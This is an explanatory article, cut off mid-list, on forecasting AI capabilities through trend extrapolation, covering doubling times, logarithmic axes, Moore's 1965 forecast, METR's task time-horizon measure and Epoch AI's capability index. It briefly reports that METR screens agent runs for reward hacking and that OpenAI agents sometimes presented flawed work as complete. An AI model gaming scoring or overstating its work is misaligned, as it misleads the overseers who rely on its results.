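# Forecasting AI capabilities: trend extrapolation, exponential growth bias, forecast accuracy and event counts

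## Capability forecasts and exponential growth

A capability forecast is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do at some future time. Capability here means success on specified tasks, such as answering exam questions or fixing software bugs. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many forecasters then use trend extrapolation, which means plotting past measurements against time, fitting a curve to them and extending it into the future. The curve is very often an exponential.

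Trend extrapolation is one of several ways to forecast AI capabilities. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list it alongside economic models, comparison with similar past events, prediction markets and expert judgement, and call all of these methods noisy. Their own forecasts come from an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Small specialist groups also make forecasts, among them the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. These groups get much of their data from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and publishes a chart of the length of tasks they can complete.

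The audience for that chart extends well beyond researchers. A New York Times article of April 2026, carried by The Indian Express, described Wall Street investors searching it for signs that the AI boom was slowing or speeding up, while technology companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in the hope that the line would keep climbing. Governments use it too. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD back the International AI Safety Report, which tells policymakers what AI can do and what risks it poses. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were already issuing an update nine months after the first edition.

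### Levels and dates

A forecaster can predict the level of AI capability at a given date (a level forecast) or the date at which AI will reach a given level (a date forecast, which people in the field call a "timeline"). Either can be read off a curve fitted to capability over time. As long as capability never falls, the two forms carry the same information, because the chance that AI reaches level L by a given year equals the chance that capability in that year is at least L.

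A forecast of a single year or capability level doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is, so careful forecasters attach probabilities. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continues without major disruption. The combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

Respondents answer the two forms differently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) put half its questions in a "fixed-years" form (how likely is this within 10, 25 or 50 years?) and half in a "fixed-probability" form (by which year is this 10%, 50% or 90% likely?), and the form affected the answers to every prediction question. In a 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the fixed-probability form produced timelines 57% shorter. In the 2023 survey, the 50% point was 17 years away in the fixed-probability form and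 34 years away in the fixed-years form. Nobody knows which form is more accurate. Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight, so their 2047 estimate depends partly on that choice.

The wording of the capability level matters even more. In the same survey, the even-odds year was 2047 for the automation of all tasks and 2116 for the automation of all occupations. The two questions differ in a few other ways, but a gap of almost seventy years between such similar terms suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind.

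Recent forecasts give much nearer dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in the AI Futures Project's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

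### Doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If its value now is x₀ and it takes a time d to double, then after a time t its value is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/d)

The exponent t/d is the number of doublings in time t. If d is 6 months, the quantity doubles four times in two years, growing 16-fold. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, so each increase is a smaller fraction of the total.

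Forecasters most often quote the doubling time d, but the yearly growth factor is easier to picture. If d is in months, that factor is 2^(12/d).

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4× | 2.8× | 13.3 years |
| 12 months | 2× | 8× | 6.6 years |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 35× | 3.9 years |
| 4 months | 8× | 512× | 2.2 years |
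| 3.6 months | 10× | 1,024× | 2.0 years |

The bottom three rows span the doubling times that METR has reported for its task-length trend, from about 7 months over the long run to 3.6 months. The shorter figure is a November 2026 estimate from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The last column comes from solving the formula for time. Reaching a level L takes d · log₂(L/x₀), where log₂(L/x₀) is the number of doublings from x₀ to L. A hundredfold rise is about 6.6 doublings, whatever the quantity.

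The last two columns of the table show that the same disagreement between forecasters looks much larger in a forecast of the level than in a forecast of the date. If one forecaster expects a doubling time of 7 months and another expects 4 months, their forecasts of the level in three years differ by a factor of more than 14, but their forecasts of when the quantity will have grown a hundredfold differ by less than two years. A mistake about the threshold also shifts the date only a little when growth is fast, because if the level that matters is twice as high as the forecaster assumed, the date slips by exactly one doubling time.

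Two measurements are enough to calculate a doubling time, which is the time between them divided by the number of doublings. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that the software tasks the best AI systems complete half the time grew from about 40 minutes of human work to over two hours between January and August 2025. A threefold rise is 1.6 doublings, which over seven months gives a doubling time of about 4.4 months, or slightly less because the later figure was over two hours. This is weak evidence of exponential growth, because a straight line fits two points as well as an exponential curve does.

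### The logarithmic axis

With more than two points there is a simple visual test. Taking logarithms of both sides of the growth formula gives

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x₀ + t/d

which is the equation of a straight line in t with slope 1/d. A logarithmic axis does this conversion on paper. Equal distances along it stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 500 to 1,000. On an ordinary axis equal distances stand for equal amounts. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, and the steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is shrinking (superexponential growth); if it bends downward, growth is slowing.

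*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports task lengths of 30 seconds, 4 minutes, 40 minutes, 3 hours and 12 hours for successive AI models. On a linear axis with one millimetre per minute, the first point is half a millimetre high and practically invisible, the third is 4 centimetres high, and the last is 72 centimetres high. On a logarithmic axis with one centimetre per doubling from the first model, the five points are at 0, 3, 6.3, 8.5 and 10.5 centimetres, and a reader can see all of them.

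A linear axis also makes progress appear to start later than it did. In any exponential, seven-eighths of the final height comes from the last three doublings, so the curve looks flat for a long time and then seems to take off, even though the growth rate is constant. If someone redraws the chart a year later, the apparent take-off point will have moved to the right.

Logarithmic axes make errors look small. A point a third of a doubling above the fitted line is hardly noticeable, yet its value is 26% higher than the fitted value. The axes also show the increase from 12 to 24 hours as the same distance as the increase from 30 seconds to a minute, though the first may be worth much more to an employer.

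### Moore's extrapolation of 1965

The most famous forecast of this kind was about computer chips, and Gordon Moore made it in the mid-1960s while directing research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points, dating from 1959 to 1964, and extended it to 1975. The forecast covered about twice as many years as the data.

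In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) plotted the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. Adding components made each one cheaper until manufacturing defects spoiled too many chips. Moore put this number at 50 and observed that it had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year". He extended that rate for ten years to forecast 65,000 components in 1975, which is close to 2^16, or sixteen annual doublings from a single transistor in 1959.

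Moore expected the rate to hold in the short term. He called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", but saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years. He based his nearer forecast, about 1,000 components by 1970, on manufacturing costs. Growth from 50 to 1,000 components in five years implies a doubling about every 14 months, slightly slower than yearly doubling.

Besides extrapolating the trend, he checked whether a chip with 65,000 components could physically exist. Engineers could already build transistors two-thousandths of an inch apart, or a quarter of a million per square inch. At that density, 65,000 would take up about a quarter of a square inch, and silicon wafers were an inch or more across. He also found no fundamental obstacle in overheating or manufacturing defects.

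The forecast did well. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings of chip complexity in those ten years, where Moore had expected ten. His forecast for the end of the period was therefore twice the actual level, a timing error of about one year in ten.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), who had since co-founded Intel, attributed a rise in complexity of about 65,000-fold since 1959 to three causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20, finer lines for a factor of about 32, and circuit and device designs that wasted less of the chip's surface for the remaining factor of about 100. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer at the same pace, but thought that reducing wasted surface could add only perhaps another factor of four. He therefore predicted that by the end of the decade complexity would double every two years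 instead of every year. Popular accounts tend to omit this revision. The New York Times article in The Indian Express describes yearly doubling and then says that the observation held for more than 50 years, although Moore had given up the yearly rate after ten.

### What a trend line leaves open

Moore's 1965 chart showed the number of components per circuit at which the cost per component was lowest, while his 1975 chart showed the approximate number in the most complex circuits. Both measures count physical objects. AI capability has no such natural unit, so it is harder to choose what to plot. A percentage score on a benchmark cannot keep doubling, because it cannot exceed 100%. Task length has no such ceiling, but using it to forecast the date of an event requires knowing what length corresponds to that event. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used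 task length to forecast when AI companies would rather dismiss their human programmers than stop using AI for coding. They acknowledged that nobody knows what task length corresponds to that point, or whether any finite length does.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast shows how much the predicted date depends on the choice of measure and method. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027 for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. An exponential fitted to AI company staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028, and one run of a model in which AI accelerates its own development gave February 2027. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest reason for their new dates was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster the company was now making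 progress. Several of the extrapolations rest on that estimate, which is harder for outsiders to check than the extrapolations themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Nearly everyone who charts exponential growth puts calendar time on the horizontal axis. Moore did, and METR plots each model at its release date. But AI systems do not improve just because time passes. The AI Futures Project's model instead tracks capability against effective compute, the computing power that goes into a system adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a capability doubles whenever effective compute quadruples, its doubling time in months is the time developers take to quadruple effective compute. If they cut their spending, the line bends on the calendar chart but stays straight on the compute chart. Another option is event time, which counts specified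 events such as model releases or solved problems. If the events are releases, two successive ones are one step apart, whether three weeks or a year separated them.

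## The time horizon: how the best-known trend is measured

The time horizon on METR's chart is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because ordinary benchmarks no longer separate the best models once those models get nearly every question right, and because a score on one benchmark does not convert into a score on another. Human working time puts GPT-2, a 2019 model that could manage tasks of a few written words, on the same scale as models that finish programming jobs that take people hours.

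The horizon describes how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time an AI spends working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its latest measurements, explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Solving a thousand one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than one long task, because a thousand people could share the work. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem.

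### Timing people

The 2025 suite had 170 tasks from three collections. The largest, HCAST, supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people between one minute and about 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems, all rated at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, which are single steps of a programmer's work, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, and take seconds. METR needed these to extend the chart back to 2019, because models from before 2023 failed everything longer than a minute.

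For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents, had their screens recorded, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times (for two attempts, the square root of the product of their times). If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half.

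METR drops failed attempts, and only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. For 21 tasks, nobody had produced a usable time, so researchers estimated one for each.

### From success rates to a horizon

An AI agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and keeps track of its work. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task; METR now uses six runs. A program scores every run as a success or a failure, so an agent that completes most of an eight-hour task usually scores zero. METR also searches the runs for reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, and human reviewers check the suspicious ones. Each task from a large family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that a dozen variations on a crossword puzzle do not dominate the result.

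The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running between 0% and 100%, to each model's results. The formula is

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The fit finds two numbers for each model. One is h, the 50% horizon: when t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. The other is β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

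odds of success = (h/t)^β

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model with the longest horizon in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so 4 = (59/15)^β, which gives a β of almost exactly 1. This model's odds of success are therefore roughly 59 minutes divided by the length of the task. The table applies the curve to five of the paper's example tasks.

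| Task | Human time | Success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve |
|---|---|---|
| Say which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds | over 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 87% |
| Write a script to convert data from one format to another | 56 minutes | 51% |
| Make a program for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster | 8 hours | 11% |

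These are averages for tasks of each length, and results on individual tasks vary widely. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore means something between being able to do half of all tasks of that length and having an even chance on each one.

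The curve also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Across the models in the 2025 paper, this logarithm accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption and obtained horizons that predicted the results better. This finding is relevant to whether human time is a meaningful scale.

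### The line through the models

METR then plots each horizon against the date the developer announced the model and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. In the 2025 paper, the slope of that line gave a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by bootstrapping. They randomly resampled the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times, recalculated the doubling time each time and measured how much it varied.

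The slope of the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. For example, if the suite contains one-hour tasks that are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is overestimated by a similar factor, which shifts the line upward without making it steeper.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests whether errors in the human times affect the trend. METR treats those times as exact, although many are based on a few attempts. Changing how the analysis handled them changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every case. The horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent timing error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The blog post does not test one possible bias. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its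 strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower than it was.

### How the trend has changed

In the 2025 paper, a fit to models released from 2023 onwards, excluding the very short tasks, gave a doubling time of 191 days, close to the long-run figure. A fit to models from 2024 alone gave about three months. Kwa and colleagues saw that progress might have sped up, but they had only six models from 2024 and early 2025 to judge by. They suggested that developers had begun training models specifically to carry out long sequences of actions, and they could not tell whether this would keep speeding up progress or give a one-time boost.

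In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring was faulty or a task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which had a small effect.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
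|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The original suite's long-run doubling time is 196 days here instead of 212 because METR added newer models during 2025. The new suite's long-run doubling time depends partly on the original suite, because METR reused its earlier estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

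Where the two suites differ, the new one shows faster growth because it gives older models shorter horizons and newer models longer ones. The horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, though neither model had changed. METR says this is probably because the added tasks had a slightly different spread of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

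By spring the longest tasks in this suite were also too short. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In the November 2026 update, which gave the 3.6-month doubling time, Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a story in MIT Technology Review.

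A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That is almost twice as fast as the trend since 2019 and faster than the 131 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for models since 2023, but slower than the 89 days it gave for models since 2024. Whether the November figure shows a new acceleration therefore depends on which of these trends it is compared with.

### Uncertainty at the top of the chart

METR's measurements are least precise for the horizons that attract the most attention. Lee reports that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

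To estimate a model's 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. It has dozens of these for a weak model, but for a model with a 12-hour horizon it has to rely on the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. People had been timed on only five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The uncertainty is greater on the upper side because the model's many successes on shorter tasks rule out a very short horizon, while few tasks are long enough for failures on them to rule out a very long one.

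Flat curves make the problem worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as 27 minutes. By the odds formula, β is about 0.58, against 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a curve that flat, raising the success rate on tasks near the horizon from 50% to 60% doubles the horizon. If only ten tasks lie in that range, one extra success is enough to double it, which would take 3.6 months on METR's latest trend line.

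Adding more long tasks does bring the upper end of the interval closer to the central estimate. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end was 4.4 times the central estimate with the original suite and 2.3 times with Time Horizon 1.1. But long tasks are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that if 50 tasks of 32 hours each were added, having two people attempt every task would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

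### The 50% bar

When METR published the Mythos result, Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, regards unreliability as their main weakness, and the chart does not address it. He also disputed that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly every task in the suite, because it would still fail plenty of them if the required success rate were 80% or 95%.

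METR replies that the trend looks much the same at a higher success rate. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 213 days and the 50% horizon every 212. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon, a gap of two doublings. If that gap stays constant, the 80% horizon would follow the same growth as the 50% horizon, reaching any given task length about 14 months later.

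The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has not always stayed constant, though. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, with a horizon almost 11 times as long as its 80% horizon. The Decoder notes that its 80% horizon, 27 minutes, was about the same as older models had managed.

METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, which are hard to write and to time. A few broken tasks could also decide the result. If 2% of the tasks have faulty scoring, no model can reach 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's curve does give a 99% horizon of about 38 seconds, but the fit is poor there because success rates jump at around one minute, where the tasks change from METR's own short ones to HCAST. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but has not measured them.

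METR's human contractors were not perfectly reliable either, succeeding in 286 of 558 attempts. This comparison somewhat favors the AI systems, because METR encouraged the contractors to give up on tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time.

### Clean tasks and messy work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He considers the tasks unrealistic, and the group who set the human times too small and too similar to METR's own researchers. Much of his first point comes from Kwa and colleagues, who themselves listed ways the tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, so the goal has to be precise. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few tasks have tight resource limits or penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the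 agent changes it.

They also tried to measure how much this matters by scoring each HCAST and RE-Bench task on how many of 16 kinds of messiness it had, such as an unfamiliar situation or a need for real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2 and none was above 8, whereas they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8% lower. But success rates improved by about the same amount over time on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks. For tasks under an hour, they rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves.

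This is reasonable evidence that messiness lowers the trend line without making it less steep, at least within the range tested. That range does not include work as messy as a real research project, and Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be much slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job. METR has since found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on an automatic test.

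The time a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the project. In another experiment, METR gave contractors five real problems that its staff had already fixed in its own code. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI agents' results matched the benchmark's predictions when task length was based on the contractors' times, but fell short when it was based on the maintainers' times. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. At the same ratios, a 27-hour task on METR's scale might take someone who knows the project between one and a half and five and a half hours.

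### The choice of tasks

A different set of tasks can change the trend's slope as well as its level. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source software, and got a doubling time of about 70 days for recent models, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on their own suite. They traced the difference to the human completion times in SWE-bench Verified, which are annotators' estimates. The annotators had underestimated how long the easiest bugs take, which shortened the horizons of the weaker models and made later growth look faster.

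Nearly all of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. A computer can check the answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that AI progress may have sped up less on work whose answers are harder to check.

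METR accepts that time horizons would differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work. It responds that it has found similar exponential growth in other domains, from different starting levels. That supports the shape of the trend, but the different levels mean that a horizon measured on software tasks is no guide to how long a task AI can manage in, say, law.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

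Since September 2026, AI companies have published figures on how their own staff use AI agents, which allow METR's trend to be compared with real work. The technology writer Ramez Naam made this comparison in November in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He found that agents reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.

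To measure benchmark performance, Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates from a model's results on many benchmarks. Among the models METR had tested, each increase of about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. The horizons predicted from this relationship were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam added that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon had grown far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's trend would imply.

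METR's experiment on its own code makes the size of the gap less surprising. It suggests that context alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18, because company researchers know their projects and METR's contractors do not. That would leave a factor of roughly 2 to 7 at OpenAI, and 2 to 8 at Google, to be explained by messiness, errors in the human-time estimates and any weakness in the ECI conversion. Naam's larger numbers are also relative to horizons predicted from ECI, which METR did not measure directly.

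His claim about growth is more serious. A constant gap would only delay the trend, but a widening one would mean that the benchmark overstates the speed of progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has figures that allow a rough check. From March to October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If all tasks in a band are assigned the band's geometric mean length (2.8 or 5.7 hours), METR's formula gives the following horizons.

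| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 2.6× |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3× |

At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubles about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. At 80% it hardly grows. The two rates differ because the curve became flatter, with β falling from 1 to about 0.66. Agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Naam's finding of slow growth therefore holds at the 80% success rate he chose but mostly disappears at the 50% rate METR usually quotes. The October figure of 2.2 hours also falls within the 1.5 to 5.5 hours that METR's 27-hour horizon implies for people who know the project.

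This calculation has several weaknesses. The 80% figures lie far below both bands, so they depend entirely on the shape of the curve. OpenAI's task lengths are estimates. Researchers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and if they choose harder ones as agents improve, success rates will rise more slowly than ability.

OpenAI's figures also vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The last figure suggests that AI does not do well at every kind of programming. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, and says that agents remained weak at planning experiments and at research judgment.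 Work that agents presented as complete could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

METR's November update also tested judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score work, and that they usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more open-ended tests, was not surprised that models fell short on them. Choosing a research direction is hard to train for with reinforcement learning because it can take months to learn whether the choice was good.

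## What a unit of capability means on a trend chart

Naam could convert ECI points into task lengths because models with a higher ECI generally have longer time horizons. Plotted against release dates, the ECI of the best models has risen in roughly a straight line, while their time horizons have grown exponentially. Someone who sees only the ECI chart will probably conclude that AI is improving steadily, and someone who sees only METR's chart, drawn on a linear axis, that progress is accelerating sharply. Both charts describe the same models, so the difference must come from the units on their vertical axes.

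### Estimating ECI

Because any one benchmark separates models for only a few years, Epoch AI joins many together using item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. For ECI, the students are AI models and each benchmark counts as one question. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

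expected score = σ(α · (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped function that METR also uses. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

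A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the actual scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link the benchmarks they did take. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Before this search, Epoch AI rescales the scores to allow for random guessing and known errors. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of the original FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, were faulty. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the straight line over time comes from the scores.

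The scores don't determine where zero lies or how big a unit is. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves the differences between them, and therefore the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every C and D while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic calculates its own ECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out that Anthropic at first assigned the 130 to the wrong model, because it had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

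### One chart as the logarithm of the other

METR's formula, σ(β · (log h − log t)), has the same form as Epoch AI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. If ECI behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, a steady rise in ECI means that the horizon has a constant doubling time.

Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 · C − 4.58), where C is its capability. The formula has an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). It implies that the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year, so their horizons should double about every four months. On today's scale, 0.19 units is about 4.5 points, close to the five points per doubling that Epoch AI quotes.

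The match is even closer when both estimates use the same tasks. Fithian applied item response theory to METR's own data and estimated each model's ability. After a linear rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996.

A model's overall score is nearly enough to work out its horizon. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, recovered the exponential trend using only the percentage of tasks each model solved and the list of task lengths, assuming a β of 0.7 for every model.

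Suppose a test suite has 120 tasks, with ten in each doubling of length from one minute to 4,096 minutes (about 68 hours), and each model solves the shorter tasks and fails the longer ones. A model that solves 60 tasks has a horizon of about 64 minutes, and one that solves 70 has a horizon of about 128. Every ten extra tasks double the horizon, so if successive models gain 20 tasks a year, the horizon quadruples every year.

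The LessWrong post goes too far in concluding that the exponential is almost a tautology. If the suite's task lengths were spread evenly by the minute, models' scores would change, but their horizons would stay about the same because they would still start failing at the same lengths. A METR employee replied that the trend rests on facts that could have been otherwise, including that raw scores have risen at a fairly constant rate and that models consistently find longer tasks harder. The second fact does not hold everywhere. Fithian cites METR's own finding that the time humans needed did little to predict AI success on video-understanding tasks, and another team's similar result for a broad range of paid work.

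### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens sorted measurements into nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales, a classification summarized by EPFL, the Swiss university. Nominal scales only name categories. The others differ in how much a reader may conclude from the numbers:

- An ordinal scale gives only the order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the gap between first and second may be a second or an hour. Any change that keeps the order is harmless.
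- On an interval scale equal differences mean equal amounts, but zero is arbitrary. Dates are an example: the time from 1990 to 2000 equals the time from 2010 to 2020, but the year 2000 is not "twice" the year 1000.
- A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Weight and duration are ratio scales.

Claims about acceleration compare the sizes of successive gains, so they need at least an interval scale. In the table, five imaginary models come out a year apart, and each scores ten points higher than the last on an index like ECI. The other columns convert the index into minutes, which double every five points, and into two more scales that keep the models in the same order.

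| Year | Index | Minutes | (Index − 100)² ÷ 10 | 100 × √(index − 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 1 | 10 | 316 |
| 2 | 120 | 4 | 40 | 447 |
| 3 | 130 | 16 | 90 | 548 |
| 4 | 140 | 64 | 160 | 632 |
| 5 | 150 | 256 | 250 | 707 |

Progress is steady on the index, speeds up in the squared column (gains of 30, 50, 70 and 90) and slows down in the square-root column (131, 101, 84 and 75). In minutes, the gains get much larger while the doubling time stays at six months. So "AI progress is speeding up" has no definite meaning unless the speaker names the unit. When METR's researchers ask whether progress has accelerated, they mean whether the doubling time has shrunk, so they are in effect using the logarithm of working time as the unit.

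### The argument that capability has no natural unit

Critics of these charts argue that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. Their argument has four steps:

1. To say that progress is speeding up, slowing down or halfway to a goal, one needs a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of capability.
2. Existing measures record success on chosen sets of tasks, which is related to capability in general but is not the same thing.
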